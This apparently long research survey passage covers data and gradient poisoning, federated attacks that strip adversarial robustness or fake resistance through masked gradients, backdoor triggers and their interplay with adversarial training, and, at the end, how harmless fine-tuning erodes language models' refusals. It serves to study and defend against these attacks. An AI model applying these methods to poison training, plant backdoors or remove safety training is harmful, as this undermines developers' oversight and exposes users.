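Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only alter images, in a system that keeps training on new data as it arrives. This attacker sees the current weights and adjusts each incoming batch within a small poison budget. After this preparation, a final poisoned batch lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 points, depending on the settings, compared with 1 to 3 points without the preparation.

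The largest of these drops, 12.0 points, came from a variant that also raised the optimizer's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1, which an attacker who only supplies images is unlikely to be able to do. Without that change, the largest drop was 11.0 points. In one series of tests, altering a tenth of the images in each preparatory batch still caused a drop of 6.2 points, compared with 12.0 points when the attacker altered all of them.

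Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, developed a way to detect such images. The attacker tunes each image to the model's current weights, so an older copy of the model should respond to it quite differently. Their measure, Memorization Discrepancy, is

D( f(x; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x; θₜ) )

where f gives the class probabilities, θₜ are the current weights, θₜ₋ₖ are the weights from k epochs earlier, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For example, over 20 epochs the probability of "ship" might rise from 70% to 80% for a clean picture of a ship but fall from 70% to 30% for a poisoned one. Comparing the current model with a much older copy separated poisoned from clean images better than comparing it with a recent one. The two groups were harder to tell apart when the poison budget was small.

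Zhu and colleagues use the measure to decide which images to correct. They change a suspicious image slightly in the direction that lowers its loss, the reverse of an evasion attack. Adversarial training, by contrast, alters every image, including clean ones.

The measure has to be computed on the training images, which a federated server never receives. It can therefore be used against the weaker version of the attack, which lowered accuracy by at most 12 points, but not directly against the false updates that lowered it by 54 points.

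### Removing the resistance of a shared model

False updates can also lower robust accuracy, an effect closer to that of the stability attacks in the previous section. In federated adversarial training, each client runs PGD on its own images and trains on the altered versions. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that undoes this training while keeping clean accuracy high.

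The attacker wants to replace the shared model G with a model R that is accurate but not resistant. If 40 clients count equally, her update makes up only a fortieth of the average, so she exaggerates it:

U = G + 40 · (R − G)

Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the shared model and 1.5 in the attacker's model. Late in training, the 39 honest clients barely change the weight and send about 2.0. She sends 2.0 + 40 × (−0.5) = −18. The average is then about (39 × 2.0 − 18) / 40 = 1.5, the value she wanted.

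One malicious client did this once, at the end of training, in each of four experiments:

| Dataset | Clients | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.5% | 85.0% | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 41.5% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 40 | 80.9% | 82.2% | 51.6% | 0.1% |
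| FakeNewsNet (news articles) | 20 | 72.8% | 78.6% | 38.0% | 5.6% |

Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets because adversarial training no longer reduced it. A server that checked only clean accuracy would accept the update.

Kim and colleagues measured robust accuracy only with ten-step PGD. A stronger attack would probably lower the accuracy measured before the replacement, so the true loss of resistance may be smaller than the table shows. They also used L2 budgets (4.5 for defence and 4 for testing on the image datasets), so their figures are not comparable with results at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

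A bigger weakness of these experiments is that the attacker already had a non-robust model, trained by all the clients together without adversarial training. A real attacker would have only the resistant shared model and her own data. Kim and colleagues therefore show how a few colluding clients can make such a model themselves. The clients alter half of their images with PGD, label each altered image with the wrong class the shared model gives it, and train the model on the mixture for five rounds. This removes the model's resistance. Another five rounds on unaltered images restore much of its clean accuracy. Robust accuracy became very low even with few colluding clients, but clean accuracy was worse than with a larger group because a few clients have too little data between them.

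### What robust aggregation can stop

An update of −18 among values near 2.0 is easy to spot. Robust aggregation rules replace the ordinary average with something that outliers affect less:

- The median rule takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one that lies closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several such updates.
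- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then applies a trimmed mean to them.

With 51 clients, the median rule works with at most 25 malicious clients, Krum with 24 and Bulyan with 12.

The single exaggerated update failed against these defences. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.3% with a trimmed mean that discarded the top and bottom 5% of values, and 41.6% with the median, compared with 42.7% without an attack.

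Kim and colleagues then made the attack gradual. Several clients send smaller exaggerations over many rounds, so that their values stay closer to the honest ones. This can work because there is no sharp boundary between the two models. When Kim and colleagues mixed the weights of the resistant and non-resistant models in different proportions, robust accuracy declined smoothly and clean accuracy stayed high. After 20 rounds of the gradual attack on CIFAR-10, with 40 clients, the results were:

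| Malicious clients | Values trimmed at each end | Robust accuracy, trimmed mean | Robust accuracy, hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%. In every row, there are more malicious clients than values trimmed at each end, so at least one malicious value always gets through. The experiments therefore show what happens when the trimmed mean is set for too few attackers. They provide less evidence about a trimmed mean that removes enough values, although trimming more also discards more honest information.

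The hybrid rule in the last column uses the median for five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean for the rest. Kim and colleagues chose those five because their outputs differed most between the resistant and non-resistant models. Protecting them helped, but robust accuracy still fell by almost half or more.

Using the median for every layer worked much better, largely preserving robust accuracy until more than half of the clients were malicious. Kim and colleagues still consider it a poor choice for privacy because the server has to examine individual updates. This is a weak reason to prefer the trimmed mean, since the server also has to sort the clients' individual values to compute it.

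A more serious drawback appears when clients differ in computing power. Kim and colleagues let only 15 of the 40 clients generate adversarial examples, while keeping the total number of examples about the same. Even without an attack, this reduced robust accuracy by 14% with the trimmed mean and 20% with the median. Because these rules discard unusual updates, they can also discard updates from the few clients that are making the model resistant.

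### Hiding among honest updates

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, had already lowered a shared model's robust accuracy in a different way, by hiding malicious updates within the natural spread of honest ones. For each weight, the malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, then all send the value 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose 27 honest clients and 24 malicious ones each send a value for one weight, and the honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The malicious clients all send 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. About two of the honest values will be lower than that, so when all 51 values are sorted from lowest to highest, the malicious ones occupy places 3 to 26. The median is the value in place 26, which is 0.4, so the attackers have set the result even though they are a minority. A median keeps the result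 within the range of the honest values, but it can still be far from their average.

Zizzo and colleagues used 51 clients and tested each defence against the largest number of attackers it should tolerate. With 24 attackers, their trimmed mean keeps only the three values out of 51 that are closest to the median.

| Dataset and rule | Malicious clients | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Robust accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, attacked |
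|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 46.2% |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 99.1% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 69.1% | 50.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 88.9% | 78.1% | 70.0% | 60.1% |

The attack was meant to disrupt training in general, not to target resistance, but on MNIST it halved robust accuracy under the trimmed mean while lowering clean accuracy by only five points. These figures are based on the best accuracy reached during training, and robust accuracy soon fell further. Bulyan did better, but it faced only half as many attackers, so this does not show that it is the stronger rule against an equal number.

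### Models that only look resistant

Krum failed more deceptively. It keeps only one update each round, so an attacker whose update it selects controls the whole model for that round. Zizzo and colleagues used this to install a model with masked gradients. The attacker trains the model with its logits divided by 100, then removes the division, which makes the model so confident that its loss gradient vanishes.

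On MNIST, the server would have measured a robust accuracy of 82.0%, almost the same as the 81.8% without an attack. When Zizzo and colleagues divided the logits by 100 again before computing gradients, they found that the true robust accuracy was 0.3%. The attack did lower clean accuracy by nine percentage points.

A later version of the attack also works against the median if the attackers can wait for a round in which they are the majority. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), 175 of 500 clients (35%) are malicious and the server picks five clients at random for each round. Malicious clients will form a majority of the five in nearly a quarter of rounds. If only 10% of clients were malicious, this would happen about once in 120 rounds. A limit on the share of malicious clients in the whole system therefore offers little protection when each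 round uses only a few clients.

The tampered models looked better than the untampered one. On CIFAR-10, the masked model had 78.4% clean accuracy and 44.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 72.7% and 40.2% for the untampered model.

Zizzo and colleagues expose models with masked gradients through certification, which computes the range of outputs a network could produce from a range of inputs. For instance, if two inputs each lie between 0 and 0.5, then twice one plus the other must lie between 0 and 1.5. Carrying such ranges through every layer can prove that no allowed change to the input alters the answer, and masked gradients don't affect the proof. The ranges tend to become too wide to prove this, so even the honest MNIST model had no certified images at its full defence budget of 0.25. At a budget of 0.1, the proof covered 91.4% of images for the honest model and none for the masked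 one. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, the figures were 60% and 0%.

At larger budgets, the server can also tell the models apart by comparing how badly the proofs fail. An attacker who knows exactly which images the server will certify could try to pass the test on those alone. On MNIST, this attack stalled after 72 hours when it had to match the results on 500 images, and on CIFAR-10 it never produced a working model. The attacker's model also actually became more resistant as she matched more images.

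The server could still miss a gradual attack because it compares each new model only with the previous round's. It accepts the new model if it keeps at least 90% of the previous accuracy scores and its certification loss changes by no more than 10%. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds, but an attack like that of Kim and colleagues could. A model that lost just under 10% of its remaining robust accuracy in each of ten rounds would end with about 35% of its original robust accuracy. Comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one would make this harder.

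### Can poisoned data do as much as false gradients?

Researchers have long regarded false gradients as more dangerous than poisoned data. A CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers, while a network may have millions of weights, so most gradients an attacker might want do not correspond to any image. Earlier work proved the two kinds of attack equivalent for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but training a deep network is not a convex problem.

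*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compares gradient attacks and data poisoning on equal terms. Poisoners normally prepare their data once, before training, but here both attackers can respond to the current weights at every step. The data poisoner starts with the false gradient she would like to send, then adjusts the pixels of a few images until their gradient is as close to it as possible. This technique, called gradient inversion, had previously been used to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that clients send.

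With ordinary averaging, false gradients reduced a small convolutional network to about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, even when they made up 1% of each batch. Poisoned images sometimes had the same effect. At 1%, the version of the attack that stays within the spread of legitimate gradients made training diverge in three of four runs. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, no previous data poisoning attack had made a neural network completely useless.

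The other two versions, which try to reverse the average gradient or turn it at right angles, only slowed training slightly at this share, perhaps because they need such large gradients. If 99% of the gradients average 1 in some direction, the remaining 1% must average −199 to bring the overall average to −1. A client can send a gradient that large, but there may be no image that produces it.

The optimizer also matters. Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, gave no protection against false gradients, but poisoned images could only slow training. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1% after four epochs. With 20% poisoned images, its best was only 61% to 63%, after 17 to 34 epochs. The attacks also worked on a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but they were much less successful and needed more poison.

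Multi-Krum helped against some attacks, but images designed to hide among honest gradients usually passed its filter. When set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients, it accepted about nine in ten of these images. With 5% poisoned images, this attack drastically reduced accuracy.

These results describe a worst case, in which the attacker knows the current weights, the optimizer and the aggregation rule, has a sample of similar data, and can insert new images into every batch. These images have valid pixel values but need not look like photographs. The attack became less effective when Bouaziz and colleagues required the images to stay very close to real photographs. Keeping a version of the model from before accuracy fell also limited the damage.

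Poisoned data can therefore be as destructive as false gradients, but it succeeds less often and under narrower conditions. The experiments measured only clean accuracy, so they don't show whether inverted gradients could remove a model's resistance without lowering clean accuracy. That would require images that imitate updates like those of Kim and colleagues.

### Aggregation defences in 2026

Recent work on federated learning mostly concerns clean performance. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) divides poisoning into attacks that degrade the model and attacks that plant backdoors. Robustness unhardening fits neither group well, because it keeps accuracy high and needs no trigger. A defence that passes the tests below might still fail to stop it.

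*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a coordinated attack in which malicious clients first send their updates to a server that the attacker runs. The server uses the updates they would honestly have sent to estimate what other clients are sending, simulates the defence, and adjusts the false updates until they should pass. The attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 92.62% to 9.22% even though the victim used MUD-HoG, a defence that tracks each client's updates over time to find malicious ones.

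Shaaban and colleagues also propose a defence. The server estimates each client's current update from its past ones and excludes clients whose updates differ too much from the estimate. It then uses the stored history to reconstruct the model without their influence. This restored accuracy to about 90% with at least 20 times less computation than retraining from scratch. The same team designed the attack and the defence, so the defence still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

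*XFED* (2026) shows that malicious clients can damage a shared model without communicating with one another. Some of the experiments simulate 10,000 clients, of which the server selects 1% in each round. The damage grew as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%, and at the higher shares the model became nearly unusable. FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another, did badly when there were few attackers and better when there were many.

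The same aggregation rules give only partial protection to language models. *FedLNS* (2026) measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words or word fragments among which a model seems to be choosing. Lower values are better. Raising the malicious share from 0% to 40% increased perplexity as follows:

| Aggregation rule | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Averaging with a limit on the size of updates | 48% |
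| Trimmed mean | 36% |
| Ordinary averaging | 28% |
| Median | 18% |
| Multi-Krum | 17% |
| FLAME | 15% |
| FedLNS | 3% |

Both limiting the size of updates and trimming them led to larger percentage increases than ordinary averaging, although each percentage is measured from that rule's own result without an attack. FedLNS, the new defence, did best at every share of attackers from 10% to 40%. But perplexity with FedLNS was 1,247 even without attackers, which is very poor for a language model, so the result may not carry over to usable models.

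## Does resistance to one attack weaken resistance to another?

Adversarial training helps a model resist small changes to test inputs, but it can make the model more likely to learn a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. There is also some evidence that backdoors make a model more vulnerable to those small changes.

### How a model learns a backdoor

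In the simplest attack, known as BadNets, the attacker chooses a target class and a small pattern, such as a 3 × 3 checkerboard. She pastes the pattern onto some of the training images and relabels them as the target class. If t is the pattern and m is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, each poisoned image is

x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The relabelled images may show ships, dogs and lorries, so the checkerboard is the only thing they share. Training lowers the loss on them by linking the checkerboard to the target class. Ordinary images don't contain it, so clean accuracy hardly changes. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 was enough for a patch like this to work every time.

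In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the pattern only to images that already belong to the target class. The labels stay correct, so the poisoned images are harder to spot. The pattern is also harder for the model to learn, because it can already predict the label from the rest of the image.

Anyone who can compute a suitable change for each image can fool a model that has generally lost resistance. A backdoor works only for an attacker who knows the trigger, but that attacker needs no computation at test time and can usually use the same trigger on every image. A trigger can also change a few pixels by far more than the robustness test allows, so a model with normal robust accuracy may still have a backdoor.

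### Adversarially trained networks learn patches more readily

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They used a clean-label attack that placed a sticker in the bottom right corner of images, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. About half of the target class carried the sticker, which is 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Adversarial training allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. Backdoor success is the share of test images with the sticker that the model wrongly assigns to the target class.

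| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted about half of the PGD attacks but almost always obeyed the sticker.

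The gap was even wider when fewer images were poisoned. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, backdoor success was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. This matters because a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called it unrealistic to poison half a class. With the sticker shrunk to a single pixel, backdoor success was 31.1% after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. Training for certified resistance had a similar effect, raising backdoor success on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

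Weng and colleagues explain the result by the features that each network uses. The attack used in adversarial training can reverse faint textures, but it can't undo a sticker, which changes pixels by far more than the attack is allowed to. An adversarially trained network therefore has fewer reliable features, and it relies much more on a sticker that appears only in the target class than an ordinary network does, since an ordinary network can recognize that class from its textures.

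One of their triggers, which sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, seems to contradict this. Weng and colleagues describe it as non-robust because it looks insignificant to people, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4% after adversarial training. However, setting a pixel's blue value to zero can change that value by far more than 8/255, so the trigger is robust in the sense relevant to PGD.

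The direct evidence for the explanation in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) was a comparison of gradient maps for example images, which one NeurIPS reviewer considered too weak. The explanation also fits poorly with one of the paper's own results, in which adding denoising layers to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6% but left robust accuracy at 0%. A network can therefore become easier to backdoor without gaining any resistance to evasion. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review proposed a narrower claim, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class. This fits the evidence better than a general conflict between the two kinds of resistance.

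### Triggers and budgets that reverse the result

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the trigger, the defence budget and the kind of change used in training. Besides the usual L∞ changes, they tried spatial adversarial training, in which the attack moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. They published a longer version in 2023. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two versions give the following results:

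| Trigger | L∞ adversarial training | Spatial adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch, clean-label | Success rises to 100% at 12/255, then falls to almost 0% at 16/255 | Almost 0% at the smallest budget |
| Faint cartoon blended into the whole image | Under 5% at 4/255 | Remains around 80% |
| Faint wave pattern across the whole image | Almost 0% at 12/255 | Remains effective |
| Slight warping of the whole image (WaNet) | Removed | Removed |

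For the checkerboard at ordinary defence budgets, these results agree with Weng and colleagues'. At 16/255, where the result reverses, clean accuracy was only about 70%. The reversal is hard to explain, because 16 brightness steps cannot erase a black and white pattern, and a larger budget should leave the network with even fewer alternatives to that pattern. Gao and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the images, a tenth of the share in Weng and colleagues' main experiment. Weng and colleagues also report the same trade-off at other budgets. A budget of 16/255 may therefore not be enough against heavier poisoning.

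Spatial adversarial training removed the checkerboard backdoor while clean accuracy stayed at about 84%. The spatial budget limits how far each number that defines the shift, stretch or rotation may move from its neutral value, and the smallest budget was 0.025. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, this budget lets a point in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture move by at most 3 × 0.025 × 16 = 1.2 pixels in each direction. Such a shift would blur a pattern of alternating single pixels or swap its colours, but most real objects would look much the same. At a similar clean accuracy, the backdoor still succeeded 45% of the time after training with random shifts, compared with 3% after spatial adversarial training.

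A blended trigger mixes a second picture into the whole image, for example at 10% strength. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the second picture has 200 there, the result is 110. L∞ training at 4/255 can change every pixel's brightness by up to 4, which brings this one part of the way back, to 106, and this was evidently enough. Shifting pixels to new positions leaves most of the faint picture intact.

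Zhao and Wressnegger found the same division between triggers. Adversarial training at 8/255 suppressed blended and warped triggers but failed against two kinds of patch. *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) also reports that robust models are easy to backdoor, with an average success rate of 96% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Since a developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined L∞ changes of up to 2/255 with spatial changes in adversarial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average backdoor success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, backdoor success fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 points. They did not measure robust accuracy, but these networks would probably do much worse against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 than networks trained on changes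 of that size.

An adaptive attack also succeeded less than 3% of the time against models adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations of 8/255. This is only weak evidence that adversarial training protects models, because the same attack succeeded at most 49% of the time against ordinarily trained models, where simpler attacks succeed almost every time.

Some unpoisoned networks have natural backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers although nobody planted them. The 2022 paper *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks for such patterns. It found one that succeeded 20% of the time on a network with an L2 defence budget of 1, and one that succeeded 60% of the time on a network with a budget of 3. Here too, more resistance to evasion did not reliably mean fewer backdoors.

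### Does a backdoor make evasion easier?

He and colleagues, who designed the Deferred Poisoning attack, compared it with five backdoors planted in a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. As before, the last three columns give the average size of the smallest successful change, relative to the size of the image:

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success | FGSM change | PGD change | DeepFool change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
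| None | 89% | – | 1.86% | 0.94% | 1.19% |
| BadNets | 83% | 95% | 1.51% | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Input-aware | 84% | 87% | 1.57% | 0.84% | 0.92% |
| Label-consistent | 85% | 90% | 1.41% | 0.76% | 0.74% |
| WaNet | 84% | 58% | 2.29% | 0.78% | 0.64% |
| SAPA | 87% | 77% | 1.34% | 0.85% | 1.01% |

Measurements by He and colleagues suggest that backdoors make a model more vulnerable, although they conclude that backdoors do not. DeepFool needed changes 15% to 46% smaller on the backdoored networks, and PGD needed changes 10% to 19% smaller. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain all of this. Even if every misclassified image counted as needing no change, a fall in accuracy from 89% to 84% would reduce the average by only about 6%. The backdoors did less damage than Deferred Poisoning, which reduced the DeepFool change to 0.32%, and He and colleagues may have meant this.

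The evidence is still limited. It comes from one ordinarily trained architecture, and the results for WaNet differ by attack. WaNet made the network look more resistant to FGSM but much less resistant to DeepFool.

A plausible reason for the effect is that a small adversarial change may imitate the backdoor's trigger and use the same shortcut. Zhao and Wressnegger describe work by Mu and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples for a backdoored model are mostly classified as the backdoor's target class, while those for a clean model spread evenly across the classes. Mu and colleagues used this finding to clean a backdoored model by making adversarial examples from a small set of clean images and fine-tuning the model on them with the correct labels.

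*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) also uses the link between adversarial examples and triggers to clean a poisoned model. It notes that an earlier method of this kind assumed that one trigger works on every image, and so offers no guarantee against triggers that vary between images.

### Attacks that combine both

An attacker who controls both training data and test inputs can plan the two changes together. Ren Pang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *A Tale of Evil Twins*. They optimized the poisoned model and the altered input jointly and found that the two reinforce each other, so a small change to one can greatly reduce the change needed in the other. (They are a different group from the designers of accumulative poisoning.)

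Testing for one kind of attack at a time can also miss a combined attack. Suppose a model's score for an image's correct class is 5 points above its score for the attacker's target. A planted trigger reduces the lead by 3, and a small adversarial change reduces it by another 3. Either one alone leaves the correct class ahead by 2, so a developer who tested them separately would see no errors on this image, but together they put the target ahead by 1.

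### Training against simulated poison

Adversarial training simulates an evasion attack at every step. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues simulate a poisoning attack instead in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. One training step runs as follows:

1. Split the batch at random into a poison group, typically three quarters of the images, and a target group.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
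3. Alter the poison group slightly so that training on it would push the model towards that wrong label for the targets.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

The third step uses gradient matching, an attack that makes the gradient of poisoned images resemble the one the attacker wants. It runs for five iterations, whereas a real attacker would use about 250. The defender can use a shorter attack because she knows the model's current weights.

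Geiping and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch with and without the defence. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials without it and in none with it, while the success rate of another attack, MetaPoison, fell from 69.5% to 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so gradient matching's true success rate against the defence could still be as high as about 14%. The test was more demanding because the attackers knew about the defence and trained their own networks with it where possible.

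The tradeoff is clearest in an experiment where the developer retrains only a network's last layer. The attacker poisons 1% of the images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that the network's internal features for them are close to those for one chosen test image.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
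| PGD adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated poison, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poison, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

Training with simulated poison reduces accuracy far less than PGD training does and takes about as long. The filter, which removes images with unusual internal features, did better on every measure here, but the poisoned images were bunched together and easy to find. The filter also relied on the exact number of poisoned images, which a real developer would not know.

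Patches are harder to simulate. With a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the training images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time using a noise pattern and 80% using a browser logo. Training with random noise patches reduced these rates to 30% and 66%, so it barely helped against the logo. Training with patches cut from other training images reduced both to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra time. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and gave almost no protection. An earlier workshop version reported a larger reduction for backdoors, from 87% to 13%.

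### Defending against both attacks at once

Filters that remove poisoned training images can fail on adversarially trained networks. Weng and colleagues tested one such filter, spectral signatures, on their clean-label sticker with 5%, 1% and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Of the images the filter removed, 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% were poisoned. Removing images from the target class at random would have given almost exactly the same shares, since 50%, 10% and 5% of that class was poisoned. On an ordinary network with wrongly labelled poison, the shares were 81.6%, 24.4% and 2.4%, so the filter did better at the two higher poisoning rates and worse at the lowest. Because the two tests differ in both labels and training method, they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

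Neural Cleanse, which works on the finished model, was more effective after adversarial training. It reconstructs likely triggers from the model, then fine-tunes the model to ignore them. For a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it lowered backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. The labels differed in this comparison too. Still, a trigger may be easier to reconstruct from a network that relies on it heavily, and Weng and colleagues suggest combining Neural Cleanse with adversarial training as a quick way to resist both backdoors and adversarial examples.

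Zhao and Wressnegger's method, A-ABL, uses the difference between patches and whole-image triggers. It first trains an ordinary network on all the data, then attacks every training image with a budget of about 2/255 and discards those whose predicted class doesn't change. This removes most images with a patch trigger, because the patch keeps the prediction from changing. Finally, A-ABL trains a new network adversarially on the remaining images, which suppresses the fainter triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it on seven backdoor attacks, three datasets and three architectures, and report clean and robust accuracy comparable to that of adversarial training alone.

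The filter depends on the first network having learned the trigger. The weak clean-label stickers of Weng and colleagues would be a hard test for it. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, they mostly failed against an ordinary network but succeeded almost nine times in ten against an adversarially trained one. The filter could therefore pass many of the poisoned images on to adversarial training, which learns this backdoor more readily than ordinary training does.

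## Can later training weaken the resistance of language models?

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests late in their training, and a little more training can undo much of this, even when the new data is harmless. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't shift a token slightly from "cat" towards "dog". The number of words changed is also an unreliable measure of how much the meaning changes, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Text therefore has no natural equivalent of a test budget of 8/255, and researchers often limit the number of tokens an attacker may add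 instead. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens, which is too many to search exhaustively.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that the goal also differs, since an image classifier should give the same label before and after a small change, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Researchers usually report attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by another language model. Resistance can also mean ignoring instructions planted in a web page or document the model reads, but the research on later training mostly concerns refusals.

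The min-max objective and the use of gradients carry over from images to language models, as does the problem that a weak attack makes a model look more resistant than it is. The theorems about defence budgets do not apply, because they depend on a measured distance between the original and the altered input. The analysis of harmful training batches applies almost unchanged, because it concerns a model's weights rather than the form of its inputs.

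### How harmless training erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each on ordinary instructions with no harmful requests or refusals. They also made versions with extra safety training, on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, these versions refused every harmful request in the test.

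Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives attack success for plain harmful requests:

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
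| The same, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| The same, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| The same, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. A developer would probably reject such a model. Qwen lost only 4.6 points after 100 examples, so its loss of refusals is better evidence than Llama's that fine-tuning can damage refusals selectively.

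The LoRA results for Llama are perhaps the most relevant in practice. After training on 5,000 examples, the model's MMLU score fell by only about three points, but it answered 44.8% of harmful requests instead of 6.2%. A developer who tested only general ability would notice little change, much as someone who measures only an image classifier's clean accuracy can miss a loss of robust accuracy.

Extra safety training did not reliably help. The versions trained on 256 safety examples refused every harmful request at first, but after full fine-tuning they answered more of them than the standard models did.

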